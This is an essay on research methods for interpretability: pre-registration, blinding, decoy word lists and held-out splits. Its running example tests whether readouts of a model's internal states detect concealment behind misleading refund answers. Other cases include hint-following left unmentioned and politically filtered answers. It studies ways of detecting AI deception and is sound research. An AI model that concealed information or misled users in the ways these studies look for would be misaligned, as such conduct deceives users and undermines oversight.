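All 12 averages were above the predicted range, so every prediction clearly missed. Nadaf counts six as falsified and six as partly confirmed, although the result for reversing sentiment was more than twice the upper limit. Calling a miss "partly confirmed" is generous without a rule for how close it has to be. Some of the excess may come from reporting each vector's best result over many layers and strengths.

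The paper's main hypothesis, which is not among the registered predictions, also failed. Nadaf reports this as openly as the missed ranges, writing "We were wrong" in the abstract. Nadaf had expected that wherever a function vector failed, the logit lens would also fail to find the right answer in the model's states. But the vectors failed in only four of 72 combinations of task and model, and the lens succeeded in three of those. In ten others, the vector worked although the lens found almost nothing.

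Sion (2026) had an even clearer warning that a registered test would fail. *Before the Choice* asked whether a model that chooses one of two routes through a small symbolic map also represents the route it rejects. A probe tried to identify the second place along the rejected route from the model's state just before its answer. To score a success, the probe had to be right in both of two related maps, which independent guessing among six places would achieve about once in 36 pairs.

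On a validation set of 77 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 0.030, close to chance. A simpler method that used the text and the model's choice reached 0.156. The protocol was already frozen, so Sion ran the probe unchanged on the locked test. There the probe succeeded on about 6 of 293 pairs (0.020), while the simpler method succeeded on about 57 (0.195). The registered rule required the probe to beat that method and three others. It beat only one of the four, so Sion recorded the criterion as not met.

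Sion then returned to the development data to find out why the probe had failed. It could not reliably identify even place names printed in the prompt, so its failure was weak evidence about whether the model represents rejected routes. An improved version reached 0.688 on the development pairs. But a method that first identified the place on the chosen route and then picked the other candidate reached 0.818, so the improved probe might also have been working by elimination. Sion labelled this work exploratory and didn't try the new probe on the locked test. A good score there would not have shown that the model represents the rejected route, though it would have looked like a late success.

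### Keeping track of plans and changes

Few projects consist of one planned test. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), which examines whether models compute intermediate results in arithmetic problems, lists the status and outcome of more than 60 analyses in a table. For analyses labeled "pre-registered", Merin froze the thresholds and labels in a version-control system before the run. For some later analyses, Merin wrote down how to interpret the result before seeing it. Others were exploratory or were pilots used only to design a later study.

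The table also shows where a registered result deserves less confidence. In one registered study, the margin in favour of an intermediate result was 0.118, short of the required 0.15. Merin then registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. The result on word problems passed, but it would have failed at the earlier threshold. The lower threshold may have been reasonable, since the second study had new controls, but someone who saw only "pre-registered" and "passed" would have too favourable an impression of the result.

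Another registered method failed on a problem where the model must have computed the value, because the model was about to write it down. Merin investigated why the method failed, designed a new one, froze it, and tested it on problems not used in the redesign. It passed on two models from different families. A third model had solved too few of its problems for the test to count, and Merin chose its replacement after learning this. The refund researcher could repair her list the same way. She could study the failed test freely, as long as she scored the new list only on conversations she had not yet seen.

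Fixing the measures in advance can also separate a deliberate change from its further effects. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, trained a small model to answer users of African American English and Singlish in their own variety of English. Before any run, they used a hash to fix which dialect features would appear in the training examples and which they would hold back for measurement. On their scale, 1 means the model's replies differ between dialect and standard English as much as the users' requests do. With the largest number of examples, the average was 1.595 for the trained features and 0.047 for the held-back ones. The four runs varied a lot, but a score based on the trained features alone would have exaggerated the general effect by a factor of about 34.

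Kou and colleagues had registered smaller numbers of examples and predicted a steady rise, which did not happen. They added the largest number later and say so. Their main claim is that one stage of training favours matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model lineages they studied. That result comes from a test they introduced after registering. The registered analysis pointed the same way in nine lineages, but the evidence was clear in only two.

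Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases by members of the US Congress to see whether the mark, which many readers associate with chatbots, had become more common. The registered plan compared releases from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and set a stricter rule, requiring the rate to rise at least 1.5-fold and by at least 0.05 per 1,000 characters. The rate rose 1.55-fold and by 0.056.

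But the plan also included a check on the cleaning of the texts. Press releases often begin with a place name and a dash, which isn't evidence of how the writer uses dashes. After cleaning, no more than 2 per cent of releases were supposed to have a dash left near the beginning, but about 5 per cent did. The full rule was therefore not met as written, and Czuma calls the result exploratory.

Even so, the rise is probably real. When Czuma ignored the first 120 characters of every release, the ratio was still 1.55. The same offices also used more em dashes than before, and hyphens didn't become rarer, which they would have if software had been converting them to em dashes. Most of the rise came in 2025, which the registered comparison doesn't show. The rate was about 0.10 in 2022, 0.12 in 2024 and 0.22 in 2025. If the later period had covered just 2023 and 2024, the ratio would have been only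 about 1.1.

### When the researcher can run the test first

Anyone can download a model with open weights, run the whole test in private, adjust the word list until it passes, and register it the next day. The investigators of a heart trial can't do this, because they can't know the result before they enrol the patients. Sion's run on 4,800 test maps took less than 18 minutes and 75 US cents, and 20 repeated runs gave exactly the same internal states. A private run on the same prompts would therefore show exactly how the registered test will turn out, and a registry could not detect that run.

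Running a model takes little time and money, so it is easy to test a fixed list on fresh data. The refund researcher can register her list and code first, then use conversations that did not exist on that date. She can wait for next month's customers or ask a colleague to write new questions. She can also register a template and use a public random number drawn later, such as a lottery result, to choose the products, sums and complaints that go into it.

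Rehearsing on old conversations then does no harm, because words that did well there only by chance lose their advantage in the new ones. She may also learn which words really do accompany misleading answers, which is what rehearsing should teach her.

The researcher must also decide in advance how many new test sets to draw. If she draws five and reports only the best result, a 5 per cent false alarm rate becomes 23 per cent. It helps if someone else draws the set, or if it is determined by a random number from a date fixed in advance.

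Testing the same list on another model is nearly as easy, but it tests a slightly different claim. The second model may conceal nothing, or express concealment with different words, so a failure doesn't refute the result for the first model. A success may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because models often learn from similar text. If that text links refund disputes with "fake", both models may show the link without concealing anything. Their vocabularies also differ, so a word that is one token in the first model may be two in the second. She needs a rule for this in her entry, or she will again be free to choose word forms.

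### Building the list on one part and testing it on another

When no new conversations are available, for example because a company will release only one archive, the researcher can split the existing conversations at random. She uses one part to build the list however she likes and does not look at the other until the list is final. She then scores the list once on the held-out part. Splitting leaves less data for each step, and under her own entry the held-out part must still contain at least 60 unequal pairs.

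Sion locked its test data as strictly as a single researcher reasonably can. The two sets of maps came from different random seeds and shared no prompts. Sion froze the 16 trained predictors, sealed the correct answers separately from the model's states, and logged the one time the evaluation opened them. But Sion describes the seal as "not encryption that would resist an administrator". The lock would be more convincing if a second person kept the locked data.

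Revising the list even once after scoring it on the locked part spoils the test. Suppose the researcher scores her 18 words there and gets the expected 1.8 to 1.8. She then notices a few words that appear only before honest answers and removes them as poor choices. The expected score is now 1.8 to 0.2, which again strongly favors the misleading answers. Trying several lists on the locked part and reporting the best would also spoil the test. Sion therefore treated the locked test as "consumed" after one use. The researcher can still use her locked part to develop ideas, but she needs other data to test them.

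Near-duplicate prompts can spoil a split before anyone looks at it. Nadaf had eight wordings of every question and trained probes on 80 per cent of the data. If he had assigned each wording to a part at random, the chance that a question in the test part had none of its seven siblings in the training part would have been

$$0.2^7 \approx 0.000013,$$

or about 1 in 78,000. Practically every test question would have been a rewording of something the probe had already learned. Nadaf avoided this by keeping all eight wordings of a question in the same part.

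Other studies took similar precautions. Sion made 16 variants of each map and kept them in the same part of the data. Merin added 40,000 maths questions to the training data after removing any that reworded a test question. Cárdenas Piepereit used different worked examples in the prompts that sorted objects into groups than in the prompts that measured the model's states. The refund researcher should likewise keep all conversations from one customer, one order or one template in the same part.

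Even a clean split gives no protection against something like the automatic pager alerts, which would put the same word into both parts.

### Objections to pre-registration

In 2020 Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that pre-registration does nothing to improve a weak theory. A statistical test is evidence about a theory only to the extent that the theory implies the prediction. A theory that tightly implies its prediction leaves the researcher few choices to fix in advance, and when a looser theory leaves a choice arbitrary, writing it down beforehand doesn't make it less so.

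In the refund study, the idea of concealment doesn't imply that "fake" should reach the top ten in layer 30. If a list registered in advance succeeded on fresh data, that would show that the eleven words accompany misleading answers, but the researcher would still need an argument that they indicate concealment. Without a registered list or some other safeguard, she would not even know that the words accompany the answers. Choosing the list in advance is therefore most useful when the theory doesn't determine which words should appear.

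Berna Devezer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that pre-registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistical inference. It is unnecessary when a researcher can account for the selection directly. In the earlier example with 100 conversations of each kind, a fixed rule picked about 90 words and produced a score of 90 to 0. The researcher could shuffle the labels "misleading" and "honest" a thousand times and reapply the rule after each shuffle, including the choice of words. She would keep getting scores of about 90 to 0, so her original result would no longer look unusual. This works only if she can state the rule exactly, because a computer can't repeat a choice she made by eye.

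Sion's study also shows why registration is not sufficient. The first plan for a later experiment treated 0.25 as the chance of getting both members of a pair right. In simulations where the two predictions tended to be opposites but contained no information about the correct answers, the result counted as a success under this plan every time. Sion found the mistake and changed the plan before collecting the data. Registering the original rule would only have committed Sion to a bad test. The refund researcher can find errors like this by running her code on invented readouts first.

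Researchers also often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies from *Psychological Science* articles with preregistration badges. Only two followed their plans exactly. One study disclosed all of its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

Some changes are sensible, and a rule against all of them would force researchers to repeat mistakes they had already found. Cárdenas Piepereit wanted to compare objects that a model could recognise but not name with objects that it could neither name nor recognise. The second group contained only 27, 5 and 6 objects in the three models, so he replaced it with objects that the model could name. He did this after seeing the size of the groups but before measuring the states he wanted to compare. The paper lists the change, so readers can decide whether it could have favoured a particular result. When a change comes after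 the results, a paper should give the outcome under both the old rule and the new one.

In language-technology research, the main worry about pre-registration is that it may discourage exploration. Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the field adopt pre-registration, offered sets of questions for different kinds of studies, and argued for Registered Reports. Two years later, Anders Søgaard and colleagues presented the cases for and against pre-registration in a dialogue. They discuss several dangers, including a bias towards confirmatory work, less willingness to take risks, and the use of registrations to claim an idea before doing the research.

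These dangers depend on how reviewers treat work without a registration. If they reject it, researchers will tend to stick to safe questions, which would be a real loss in interpretability, where many good ideas come from looking through readouts without a plan. The researcher needs to register a plan only when she wants to claim that the eleven words predict misleading answers, and a new set of conversations may cost her less than a dollar to run. A paper can contain both the unplanned search and the registered test if it labels them as clearly as Merin's table does.

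A paper can wrongly describe its analyses as pre-registered. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four psychology laboratories had found 16 new effects and replicated them at a high rate. The team credited the high rate to careful practices, including pre-registration and large samples. Critics including Devezer and Joseph Bak-Coleman compared the article with the registration records and found that the team had registered the individual experiments but not the measures and analyses behind the main claim about replication, although the article said otherwise.

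The journal retracted the article in September 2024. In its notice, it also raised the concern that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The team accepted that the statement about pre-registration was wrong but disputed other concerns. The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence that careful practices help, though it doesn't show that they don't help or that the 16 effects are false. A word-list study could go wrong in the same way if its registration covered the prompts and the model but not the list, so readers should check that the registration includes the tokens themselves.

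## Blinding and comparison with decoy word lists

Someone who registers a word list has to get it right the first time or explain every later correction. Blind analysis instead lets the researcher keep making decisions while she works with the data, but she can't see how they affect the result until she has finished.

*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an early case of blinding. In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". He had therefore asked his machinist to build an important angle in the apparatus close to 340 degrees, but not exactly. He couldn't calculate the ratio without the true angle, so he left the angle until last.

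Small biases in selection rules can add up to a false signal. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, a physicist has 2,500 events and no real signal. She applies ten selection rules in turn, each of which should keep 90 per cent of the events, so about 872 should remain. If she tunes each rule to keep 1 per cent more events than it should, about 963 remain, which looks like a signal of three standard errors.

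### A hidden offset

The KTeV experiment measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its size, so the team had reason to worry about its own expectations. Its software displayed only a disguised result:

$$\text{displayed value} = s \times \text{true value} + C$$

The software chose $s$ at random as 1 or −1 and drew $C$ from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve had a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, while theorists expected a true value between a few ten-thousandths and perhaps 15.

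Suppose the display shows 31, and a correction to the data changes it to 28. The physicists learn that the correction moved the result by 3 units, but not whether the actual result went up or down, or whether it is now close to what they expected. KTeV had to reveal $s$ early to finish studying its errors, but it kept $C$ secret until a week before announcing the result.

An offset doesn't hide a result that is visible elsewhere. The BABAR experiment was looking for a similar asymmetry in other particles. The two curves in a plot of their decay times would have made it obvious, so the team flipped one curve and shifted both by a secret amount.

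The refund researcher has the same difficulty. An offset could hide her total while she chose the cut-off and the layers. But she would still see that "masked" came from a misleading conversation, so she needs to hide where each token came from.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Their methods for hiding a result include random noise, a systematic bias and scrambled labels (Stanford News, 2015). Sigweni and Shepperd tried blind analysis on a software-engineering experiment and found it fairly straightforward. MacCoun and Perlmutter also wanted researchers to test how well the methods work.

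Locking data away completely can hide things researchers need to see. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, physicists on the LUX dark matter experiment needed to look at all their data to find stray background particles, and hidden data might have contained the rare events they needed to understand. Locked readouts could also conceal something like the automatic pager alerts. If the labels are scrambled instead, the researcher can read every token without knowing which ones favour her hypothesis.

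### Sorting tokens blind

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* says that blinding takes at least two people, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who plans the analysis. Sorting tokens takes more, because the refund researcher already knows the hypothesis and shouldn't do the sorting herself. It could go like this:

1. The data manager collects every token that reached the top ten in either group of conversations. He lists each one once, in random order, without labels, counts, layers or positions.
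2. Two raters who don't know the hypothesis put each token into one of eight categories, such as concealment, money, apology, time or "none of these".
3. The researcher measures how well the raters agree. She settles disagreements by a rule she wrote down earlier, for example that a token counts only if both raters chose concealment.
4. The data manager saves the final list, restores the labels and counts the hits.

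In the 18-to-0 example, 38 of the 200 candidate words appear in the readouts. Raters who accept all 38 produce a score of 20 to 20, because two of the words appear on both sides and are counted twice. Stricter raters who accept half of the words produce a score of about 10 to 10, since they can't tell which side a word came from.

The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose each rater puts 50 of 1,000 tokens under concealment, and they agree on 30 of them. They then agree about 960 tokens, or 96 per cent, counting only whether a token belongs under concealment. But two raters who chose entirely different words would still agree on 90 per cent, because both would leave out the same 900 tokens. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

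$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e$ = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, kappa is 0.58 for the first pair and slightly below zero for the second. If kappa is 0.58, the category probably needs a clearer definition, and the researcher can still revise the definition as long as the labels stay hidden.

Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique works when people inspect events one at a time to decide which are signals. Raters who sort tokens also inspect items one at a time, but they can stay blind because "hidden" looks the same whichever conversation produced it. They can't rely on this if they see whole readouts, or if they need the surrounding text to decide whether "cover" refers to insurance. They may be able to tell from a passage about a disputed refund which group it belongs to.

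Fisher (2020), in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, calculates how much a guess of this kind can matter. In studies that don't assign treatments at random, analysts often choose which patient characteristics to adjust for before they see the outcomes. But characteristics such as smoking can predict outcomes. Fisher imagines analysts who deliberately choose the adjustment that makes a treatment look best, and proves that under certain assumptions

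$$\frac{\text{expected estimate, blinded}}{\text{expected estimate, unblinded}} \ge \sqrt{\text{share of outcome variance that the analyst can predict}}.$$

If an analyst can predict a quarter of the variance and the treatment does nothing, blinding removes at most half of the bias. Raters can favour a hypothesis once they have guessed it, though they seldom do so on purpose.

Blinding also can't hide what the refund researcher has already seen. The theme she chose would still let in "fake", as it would with a colleague's list, so she still needs new conversations. Blinding also doesn't correct a difference in topic or grammar between the two groups. Klein and Roodman similarly say that it doesn't correct biases that come from instruments or methods.

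A researcher may discover an obvious mistake once the labels are back. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that everyone knows is wrong just because the analysis was blind. They recommend that the paper state which changes were made after unblinding.

### Language models as raters

A language model can classify thousands of tokens in minutes, and it is blind to the results unless the prompt reveals them. The prompt should therefore leave out condition labels, counts, layer numbers and file names such as "misleading_07". The tokens should also be in random order, because sorting them by frequency in the misleading conversations puts the words most convenient for the hypothesis first.

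The wording of the question can also reveal the hypothesis to the model rating the words. If the researcher writes, "These tokens come from a model that may be hiding something. Which ones suggest concealment?", a rater that tends to go along with the prompt may well accept "private", "careful" and "cover". Asking it to choose among eight defined categories, including concealment, makes the hypothesis less obvious. Any examples in the prompt should use words that don't come from the misleading conversations, since an example such as "masked = concealment" would put one of those words back on the list.

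*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that a model built to choose between fixed options can choose by an option's name and ignore its rubric, the written definition. A narrow definition of "concealment" may then have little effect on the sorting. The researcher can instead label the categories with letters, then repeat the sorting with the letters swapped to see whether the answers change.

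The prompt is one more thing a researcher can adjust until the result looks right, so she should settle it on tokens from other conversations and save it with the exact version of the model. Agreement between two runs of the same model shows that it is consistent, but both runs share the same errors, so people should check a sample of the output for accuracy.

A researcher can also test whether a category is too wide by planting tokens whose source she knows. If the model assigns 15 of 100 tokens from cookery texts to the concealment category, that category is too wide. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory also added false events to their data, but they added an unknown number in order to hide the true count.

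### High scores without the explanation

Chen's October 2026 study shows how a rater's score can look good for the wrong reason. In automated interpretability, one language model writes an explanation of a feature, such as "words about rivers", and a second model tests it. In a test called fuzzing, the second model sees short texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

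Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run had 20 texts in which the feature was active and five in which it wasn't. The software had cut the active texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point was the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. The other texts had more marks, and in different places.

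The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Uses the explanation? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Yes | 0.838 |
| "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | No | 0.979 |
| Count the marks | No | 0.969 |

Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software, partly by inference. If the marks in the inactive texts were in random places instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks are.

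None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. For each of three models, Chen found 16 texts on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the model got 14 or 15 of them right. A registered test with another scorer also did not show that the shortcut changed which features scored well. But that test covered only 49 features, and Chen warns that it doesn't rule out harm.

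Chen controlled for this by shuffling the explanations among the features. The scorer predicted how active each feature would be at every token in new texts that lacked the position cue. The correlation between its predictions and the real activity was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so this scorer clearly did use the explanations.

A model that rates whole readouts could use similar shortcuts. If the misleading conversations are longer, it can tell the groups apart by token count. The researcher should test rules based only on length, order or capital letters, and report the best rule's score next to the rater's.

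### Decoy lists

A decoy list does for a word list what a shuffled explanation does for a scorer. It is a comparison list, unrelated to the hypothesis, that the researcher scores in exactly the same way as the real one. A single decoy gives a rough baseline, much like the control nouns that Donnelly and colleagues used. With many decoys, she can rank the real list among them:

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

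If $b$ of $m$ decoy lists score at least as well as the real list, then $p$ = (1 + $b$) / (1 + $m$). For example, if 3 of 999 decoys do as well, $p$ = (1 + 3) / (1 + 999) = 0.004. The 1 added to each count is for the real list, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.001 with 999 decoys and 0.05 with 19.

This $p$ is meaningful only if the real list would be interchangeable with the decoys when the hypothesis is false. The decoys therefore have to resemble the real list.

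| Match | How | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Same number of words and of token variants | The longer list gets more hits |
| Frequency | Same hit rate in readouts from ordinary texts | The more common words get more hits |
| Part of speech | Same mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives | A difference in grammar can favour one list |
| Closeness of meaning | Each decoy has a theme of its own, such as weather or cooking | The decoys' totals vary too little |

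Decoy lists of unrelated words can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Words on one theme tend to appear together, so their total varies more than the total of unrelated words. If $n$ words vary equally and each pair has a correlation of $r$, the variance of the total is $1 + (n-1)r$ times as large as for unrelated words. For eleven words and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 4, which doubles the standard deviation. A total three standard deviations above the mean for unrelated lists is then only 1.5 above the mean for themed lists, and $p$ rises from about 0.001 to about 0.07.

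The concealment list can also outscore decoy lists on distant themes fairly easily. Lists about privacy, mistakes and disputes are a harder test, because a refund conversation could bring up any of them. If the dispute words rise as much as the concealment words, the result doesn't support concealment in particular. The researcher should let a fixed program draw the decoys, because if she picks them herself, she can keep looking until she finds weak ones.

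### How a post hoc list beats its decoys

Comparing a word list with decoys doesn't reveal whether the researcher chose the list from the results. For example, the 18 words chosen post hoc had 18 hits in the target and none in the control, although the model concealed nothing. A decoy of 18 words drawn at random from the same 200 candidates averages 1.8 hits in each. The best of 999 such decoys might have five or six more hits in the target than in the control. The post hoc list has a larger difference than any of them, so it gets the lowest possible $p$, 0.001.

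The comparison is unfair because she selected the real list for its success and drew the decoys blindly. She can make it fair by selecting the decoys in the same way. If she takes 200 weather words that are equally common and keeps those that appear only in the target, she can expect 18 to 0 for weather as well.

Permutation with reselection applies the same idea to the labels and would reveal the problem with the 90-to-0 list. The researcher shuffles the labels among the conversations and repeats the whole word selection after each shuffle.

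| Comparison for the 18-to-0 list | Typical comparison score | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists from the 200 candidates | 1.8 to 1.8 | 0.001 |
| Labels shuffled, same 18 words | About 9 to 9 | Below 0.001 |
| Labels shuffled, words selected again | About 18 to 0 | Between 0.5 and 0.6 |

Shuffling the labels without selecting the words again does not help, as the middle row shows, because the words are still the ones that happened to do well under the true labels.

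A strong effect is still detectable with reselection. If concealment raised each word's chance of appearing in the target from 0.1 to 0.3, she would select about 54 words, compared with about 33 after shuffling, a difference well beyond chance. If the rise were only from 0.1 to 0.15, she would select 27 words, compared with 22 after shuffling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so little data.

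She has to shuffle whole conversations, because the tokens within one conversation depend on each other. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.01. If she made her list by eye, a language model could choose the words instead, with the same prompt and a fresh start for each shuffle, but the test would then apply to the model's list and not to hers.

### When the list tracks the topic

Shuffling labels can show that two groups differ, but not why. An informal pilot from 2026, *A topic detector not a lie detector*, used J-lens directions on a model that tends to give officially approved answers about China. It paired 95 sensitive questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as whether Taiwan is an independent country and whether Iceland is. The score measured how strongly words chosen in advance appeared in the model's internal states when the model didn't say them.

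For proper nouns, the score separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 0.97. But a third group of questions, which were about China but unrelated to the sensitive subjects, produced 89 per cent of the same signal even though there was nothing to conceal. This showed that the score mostly detected the topic. Blind raters would not have noticed the problem, and a decoy list of other place names would still have scored clearly lower than "Taiwan".

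In another part of the pilot, the score rose to 130 per cent of its earlier level after further training on approved answers, although the registered prediction was that it would fall. The score for words unrelated to the subject also rose, to 115 per cent, so much of the increase may have been general. The pilot used one model and one run per condition, and cost about 14 dollars.

### Counting words in the transcript

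A readout method should also do better than a plain word counter applied to the conversation. A common version gives each word a tf-idf weight and learns from labelled examples which words go with misleading answers. If the word counter predicts misleading answers as well as the readouts do, the researcher hasn't shown that looking inside the model helps.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning. On test data that differed from the training data, tf-idf (a method based on word counts) and probes often did better than language models given few or no examples.

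In 2026, a reader posted the results of one such comparison under a review of the J-lens paper. The reader had tested Neuronpedia's published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes followed a hint without mentioning it. On held-out data, the J-lens scored 0.746 and a tf-idf word counter scored 0.690. Its 0.056 lead was smaller than the margin the reader had registered in advance, so by that rule the J-lens had not proved better. The report is informal, and missing the margin doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

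The same reader ran a control on prompts without hints, giving each one the label of the matching prompt with hints. The J-lens scored 0.591, which the reader described as chance. But if the scores are AUCs, chance is 0.5, which is below the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. In that case, part of the 0.746 may have come from the prompts and not from the hidden behaviour.

In the refund study, the readouts and the counter should use the same held-out conversations and stop at the same point in each one, before the answer. A counter that also reads the answer might learn from the misleading statement itself. If the readouts beat the counter, they contain something that this counter missed in the text. That might be concealment, or it might only be more accurate information about the topic.
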